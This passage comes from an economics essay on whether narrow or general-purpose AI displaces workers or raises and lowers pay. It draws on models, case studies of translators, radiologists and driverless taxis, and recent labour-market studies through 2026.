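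Narrow AI could raise or lower pay, depending on whether it takes over the routine or the expert part of a job. A program that fills in hospital forms would leave doctors with the expert part of their work, while one that diagnoses patients would take over that part. Autor and Thompson expect doctors' pay to fall if such tools let nurses do more of the diagnosing. That change might still be very good for patients and nurses. The effect can also differ within one occupation. A coding assistant takes over routine chores for a senior engineer but replaces the skill a junior programmer was hired for.

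### Assistants and independent workers

Ide and Talamàs examine autonomy instead of breadth. In their mathematical model, people with more knowledge can solve more problems. Those who know less become workers, who attempt problems and pass on the ones they can't solve, while those who know more specialise in helping them. All AI in the model has the same level of knowledge. An autonomous AI can do either job, but a non-autonomous one can only help workers.

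An example based on the model's assumptions shows how AI's autonomy affects wages. Suppose AI can solve 85% of problems, a worker named Ana can solve none, and helping with a problem takes half as long as a worker spends on it. One AI can then help two workers like Ana, who together produce 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 units of output. An autonomous AI could have produced 0.85 units by itself, so its owner charges that much for its help, and the two workers earn 0.425 each from the remaining 0.85. If the AI can only assist, it has no other use. Because computing is plentiful in the model, its help is then free, and Ana earns the full 0.85.

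A person at the other end of the scale can solve every problem. With autonomous AI, this person can supervise about 13 AI workers, each of which passes on 15% of its problems, and earn 2 units after paying for the computing. Without autonomous AI, they earn less. Ide and Talamàs prove that, in general in their model, the least knowledgeable people do best with an assistant and the most knowledgeable do best with autonomous AI. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because a rule against autonomy leaves some computers idle.

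A government that restricted autonomy would therefore give up some output for more equal pay. A rule that restricted only breadth might neither reduce output nor make pay more equal, since a narrow system can work alone. The model assumes that anyone can work for themselves, so it has no unemployment and is better evidence about wages than about job losses. It also places all knowledge on one scale, so it cannot represent a system that is brilliant at one thing and useless at everything else.

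### Narrow tools that replace people and general ones that help

Acemoglu has spent much of 2026 arguing for "pro-worker" AI, which would make people's skills more valuable instead of replacing them. He made the case in *The Atlantic* with *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026), and in *Nature* with *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026). The fullest version of the argument is in a February paper, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026).

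The paper describes three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides anyone through a repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new field with almost no existing workers to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only technology that creates new expert tasks, like the third tool, unambiguously good for workers. But all three tools could probably run on the same AI model.

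They also describe a real assistant that helps custodial workers by explaining, for example, how to remove a grease stain. They guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to direct and monitor its delivery drivers. They argue that the two differ in what their designers intended, but admit that employers might eventually find the assistant more profitable as a monitoring tool.

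Narrow systems can also either do a person's task or help the person do it. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) contrasts two devices in an aircraft cockpit, neither of which can do anything outside aviation. The autopilot flies the plane, and pilots who rely on it get out of practice. The heads-up display projects speed and direction into the pilot's line of sight but leaves the flying to the pilot. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when the plane lands itself.

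The table sorts some of these cases by breadth and by their effect on a worker's skill.

| | Takes over the skill | Supports the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | Driverless taxi, autopilot | Heads-up display |
| Product built on a large language model | Coding assistant, for a junior programmer | Coding assistant, for a senior engineer; electrician's assistant |

Schneider Electric's AI assistant for electricians compares pictures of faulty equipment with a large collection of past problems and suggests what to try next. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it pro-worker because it lets electricians take on harder repairs. It has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. By the earlier formula, that could mean fewer engineers unless customers order much more maintenance, and the paper has no wage data to settle the question.

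A narrow tool can also fail to help its users. Autor and Manyika cite an experiment with CheXpert, a program that reads chest X-rays more accurately than two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because they often overruled the predictions when they were confident and deferred to them when they were uncertain. Its designers had built it to read the X-rays itself, and radiologists could not ask it to explain a prediction or discuss a case with it.

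The economist Joshua Gans objects that nobody knows what "pro-worker" means. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less valuable. He notes that education does the same, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. This is a strong objection to using the term in a law, since officials would have to predict a tool's effect on wages before anyone had used it. It matters less to a funder, who can back several promising tools and see which ones help.

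Acemoglu sees a connection between AGI and job losses. MIT Sloan reports that he called the ambition to build it "the enemy of pro-worker AI", because it draws attention towards systems that do more by themselves. He also argued that electricians, teachers and plumbers need tools built on data from their own work, which general-purpose models were not designed to provide. He and advocates of narrow AI would probably fund many of the same products. But a ban on general-purpose models could remove an electrician's AI assistant while still allowing driverless taxis.

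### How quickly general AI could take over work

In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published in translation, Acemoglu repeated his 2024 estimate that AI would replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He expected AI to become able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20% of the work in the American economy, by the end of the 2020s. Because earlier technologies spread slowly, he thought companies would automate only about a quarter of those tasks within the decade, or 5% of all work.

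Acemoglu acknowledges that models have since improved much faster than he expected. The estimate that AI could do 20% of work now looks too low, since AI agents can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AI could do half of all work and companies still automated only a quarter of that, they would automate 12.5% of all work. The share companies would automate is harder to judge, because it depends on employers, customers and regulators as well as on AI. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Acemoglu said that truly large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". If so, keeping AI narrow would prevent the largest displacement but also give up the largest gains from automation.

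Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, puts even more weight on how slowly organisations change. In a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Companies have to turn a model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations then have to rearrange their work, which he expects to take decades. Factory owners who simply swapped their steam engines for electric generators gained little, and it took about 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around electric power.

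He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone will answer for. AI is reducing the work of writing code, which he estimates was only about a third of the total. If AI did that third at no cost, then by the earlier formula employment would stay the same with an elasticity of 1, fall by 18% with an elasticity of 0.5, and rise by 22% with an elasticity of 1.5. His optimism therefore requires strong demand for new software, which is plausible. It also requires people to keep doing the other two parts, which a general system could eventually learn to do.

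The comparison with electricity may also overstate the delay. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an AI agent can use the same email and spreadsheets as the person it replaces. New companies can organise around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Narayanan argues convincingly that AGI would not put everyone out of work within a week of its arrival. His argument is less reassuring about job losses over twenty years, and he allows that a future discontinuity in AI progress could change his conclusion.

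He also argues that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and working unsupervised. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. A general agent can sort routine emails alone because mistakes do little harm, but it needs supervision when a mistake could kill someone. A driverless car can do high-stakes work alone because it is narrow. As long as this limit holds, a ban on general AI would most protect office workers whose mistakes are easy to fix, and would protect taxi drivers very little.

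## What has happened to jobs where narrow and general AI arrived

Narrow machines were taking over work long before chatbots existed, so economists know much more about their effects than about those of chatbots. The best-known study concerns industrial robots, which weld, paint and move parts in factories. Few of those installed before 2007 contained much AI, but they were narrow, since a robot that replaced a welder could not do the work of another trade the welder might move into.

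In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. Because a local boom might lead factories both to hire people and to buy robots, they based each area's exposure on how quickly its industries had adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60 in every 100 adults have jobs, that is roughly three jobs lost per robot. Interest rates are unlikely to explain these results because they were the same across the country. The most exposed areas had also not followed a different trend before 1990.

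The robots left nearly every other occupation open to the people they replaced, yet employment in those areas still fell. Keeping a machine narrow therefore doesn't guarantee that displaced workers will find other work nearby.

### Translators

Google Translate does one task, translation, on any subject, and became a phone app in 2010. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) reported in *Lost in translation* that translator employment declined in the parts of the United States that adopted it most. Their underlying study (Llanos-Paredes and Frey) covered 695 local labour markets. To rule out other causes, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects machine translation use but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same effect where there shouldn't be one.

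Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. This is a shortfall in job growth, so it is compatible with a June report by Michigan Public (2024) that mass job losses among translators had not yet occurred.

*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* uses a more sudden change, Google's introduction of neural machine translation. The study found that translation work on a large freelancing platform fell considerably for the languages the new system covered, and that standardised jobs were affected more than creative ones. A rise in interest rates would not have affected those languages more than others.

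The decline has since become steeper. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of American employment is down almost 20% from its peak, and their pay has slipped. General-purpose chatbots also translate well, so narrow AI may not be the only cause of the recent losses.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Inside Story quotes his prediction that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or nearly 10% more after inflation. US government forecasters expect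 radiology employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

These figures show that Hinton's advice was wrong, but they cannot show how AI affected radiologists' jobs, because there is no comparison group. Employment might have grown even faster without AI. The population is ageing, cancer rates are rising, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that radiologists can't keep up with the demand for scans.

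### Why the two professions fared differently

Translators and radiologists both faced narrow systems that were good at their central task. But a study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught. Most radiology models look for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's reading. For many translators, translating text is nearly the whole job, and the work left to them is often correcting a machine's draft. The Financial Times column argues that even inferior tools can reduce demand for new human work and make it seem less valuable.

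Demand also helped radiologists more. If AI did all their image reading, the same number of radiologists could handle about 56% more scans (1 ÷ 0.64), and employment would hold up if demand grew that much. Scans per insured patient in the United States rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and nobody lost their job. However, one reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If they spend 80% of the day reading, demand would have to grow fivefold to keep employment steady.

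Frey notes that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021, or by about 10%. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so the industry's real revenue fell unless his figures already allow for inflation. People surely translate far more text than they did in 2010, but most of the extra text goes through free software and creates no work for translators.

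Finally, the law protects radiologists' jobs. The FDA requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the chart unless the software has approval to work autonomously, which is much harder to get. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. Translators and content moderators lack this protection. A company can usually publish a machine translation of its website without anyone's approval, and Mousa reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

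It is hard to say how much each of these differences mattered. If the law mattered most, radiologists owe their jobs partly to limits on AI's autonomy, and the rule that a doctor must sign protects them much more than the narrowness of the software does.

### Driverless taxis

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. If a full-time driver gives about 100 rides a week, that is the work of roughly 5,000 drivers. The number of drivers displaced is probably lower, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. Even 5,000 drivers would be a tiny share of the national workforce, but Waymo operates in only some cities, and drivers there could notice the loss of work.

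Higher demand for rides cannot preserve driving jobs as higher demand for scans preserved radiologists' jobs, because an extra driverless ride needs no driver. The added demand may create some work in cleaning, charging and remote assistance.

Good evidence on drivers' pay is still lacking. Most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, so a driver who loses a third of their fares doesn't appear in payroll data as a lost job. The drop in income may also look like a choice to work fewer hours. A convincing study would compare drivers' hourly earnings before and after Waymo arrived in a city with earnings in similar cities where it had not yet launched.

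### Young workers and general models

ChatGPT brought general-purpose models into ordinary offices from November 2022. The most influential study of what happened to jobs next is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and now has data up to June 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could affect and divides them into five groups.

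Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%. The well-known figures of 13% and 16% come from earlier versions of the study that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

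Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample. The young workers' gap came from reduced hiring. The rate at which they left exposed jobs, voluntarily or not, fell.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that AI is not the most plausible explanation. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. In response, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still did about 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth, almost the same gap as before. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap to about 15 points, and leaving out technology firms made little difference.

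Education was a bigger problem, because the gap halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant when they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

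The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they rose by about 13 points and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment is that the fall matches patterns of AI use. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young workers' employment fell where people commonly used Claude to do tasks for them, but not where they commonly used it for help. It also fell most in the states that use Claude most. Interest rates would not obviously produce either pattern.

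The size of the effect is much less certain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar (23 and 21 points). AI is therefore probably reducing the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but 19% is probably too high for the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their figures as a causal estimate.

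### Studies that found little effect

The most serious challenge comes from a Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and journalists, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Because they knew who used chatbots, they could compare users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates would have affected both groups, so they are unlikely to explain a difference between them.

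A Danish study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, even among people who used them every day, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI declined in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, we would expect the decline to appear first at the workplaces that used them.

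That is strong evidence against a large early effect, though it has gaps. A firm that has adopted little AI might still stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve. A firm that uses AI well might also take customers from one that doesn't, causing the second firm to cut jobs. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would hide the first effect and give a misleading picture of the second.

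The Budget Lab at Yale measured how fast the mix of occupations across the American labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, its researchers report that the mix changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT. They also found no increase in AI exposure among the unemployed. They write that their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss smaller effects. A newer Yale analysis from 14 October 2026 also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

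*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for a rise in unemployment among new graduates. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a Banque de France study, examined hiring in France. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used job advertisements and employment records from 41 countries. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, focused on wages.

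| Study | How it tries to isolate AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlie and Wu | Compares summer 2026 with earlier summers, and new graduates with older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in new graduates' unemployment |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Compares more and less exposed occupations, and heavy AI users with other firms | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations; total employment at heavy users was no different |
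| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Compares foreign branches of companies that adopted AI with similar branches of other companies | Juniors became a smaller share of staff, mainly because senior employment grew |
| Edlich and Slok | Compares 321 occupations before and after 2023 by actual use of Claude | Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in exposed occupations, with no effect on employment |

Fairlie and Wu's result may be consistent with the ADP data. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a warehouse job counts as employed in their figures, while the ADP payroll figures include one fewer programmer. Fairlie and Wu did count graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant rise.

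The share of juniors can also fall without any of them losing a job. If a branch with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires 20 more seniors, juniors fall from 40% of its staff to 33%. Studying foreign branches helps separate cause from effect, because a decision made at headquarters is less likely to depend on the local job market.

The Apollo result deserves more caution. Wage growth slowed most among low-paid service workers and did not slow significantly among top earners, which is odd if AI was the cause, since people use it mostly for office work. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so a return to normal growth could produce a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI.

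Asking workers does not settle the matter either. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said they had received a promotion related to it. But 3% is only about 38 people, who may not know why their employer let them go. And if AI mainly reduces hiring, most of the people it affects would not report losing a job, because they were never hired.

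### Where displaced workers can go

These studies do not allow a simple comparison of how many jobs narrow and general AI destroy. The robot study measured total employment in local areas over 17 years, the translation studies followed one occupation, and the ADP study compared age groups over less than four years. A drop of 0.2 percentage points in one therefore cannot be compared directly with a drop of 19% in another. The studies are more useful for showing how widely the effects spread.

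A translator who lost work to Google Translate in 2015 could move into marketing or customer support, where the software could replace few workers. Chatbots can now do part of the work in all three fields. In November 2022, about 57% of the workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP data were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment in those occupations then fell 11%, which by itself would have cut the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in less exposed occupations offset about two-thirds of that loss, so total employment fell about 2%.

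Young workers as a group could still find jobs, but more of the openings were outside the office work that many of them had trained for. This fits the earlier argument that general AI can also do the work in the new occupations people move into, but it is far from proof because the payroll data don't show whether AI caused the decline.

General models can also help people change jobs. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupations, especially into IT support and office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers. A chatbot may give newcomers some of the expertise they lack, which a translation app or a welding robot cannot do. But ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to look for a better job, so chatbots may not fully explain these differences.

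### The agents of 2026

Almost none of this evidence covers the most capable AI agents. The Danish records end in December 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to draft text and answer questions. The ADP data end in June 2026, and Fairlie and Wu's end in August, a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Companies also need time to reorganise around a new system, and they may have settled their 2026 hiring plans before managers had tried one.

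The main exposure scores are also old. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely mostly on ratings made with GPT-4. These ratings cover what a language model could do with a task, but not what an agent could do working alone for a day. If agents can now do much of the work in an occupation rated as safe, comparing exposed occupations with it will understate AI's effect.

A more general system would make AI's effect on jobs even harder to measure. Most of these studies estimate that effect by comparing workers AI reaches with workers it does not, which works well when a machine only welds or only translates. If AI reduced hiring in nearly every occupation at once, few unaffected workers would be left for comparison, and the measured gap could shrink while the true effect grew. Economists would then have to rely on totals for the whole economy, where the effects of AI are much harder to separate from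 those of a recession.

For now, the clearest warning would be experienced workers losing jobs exposed to AI at a rising rate, especially at firms that have handed whole projects to AI agents. The payroll data showed no such rise up to June 2026.
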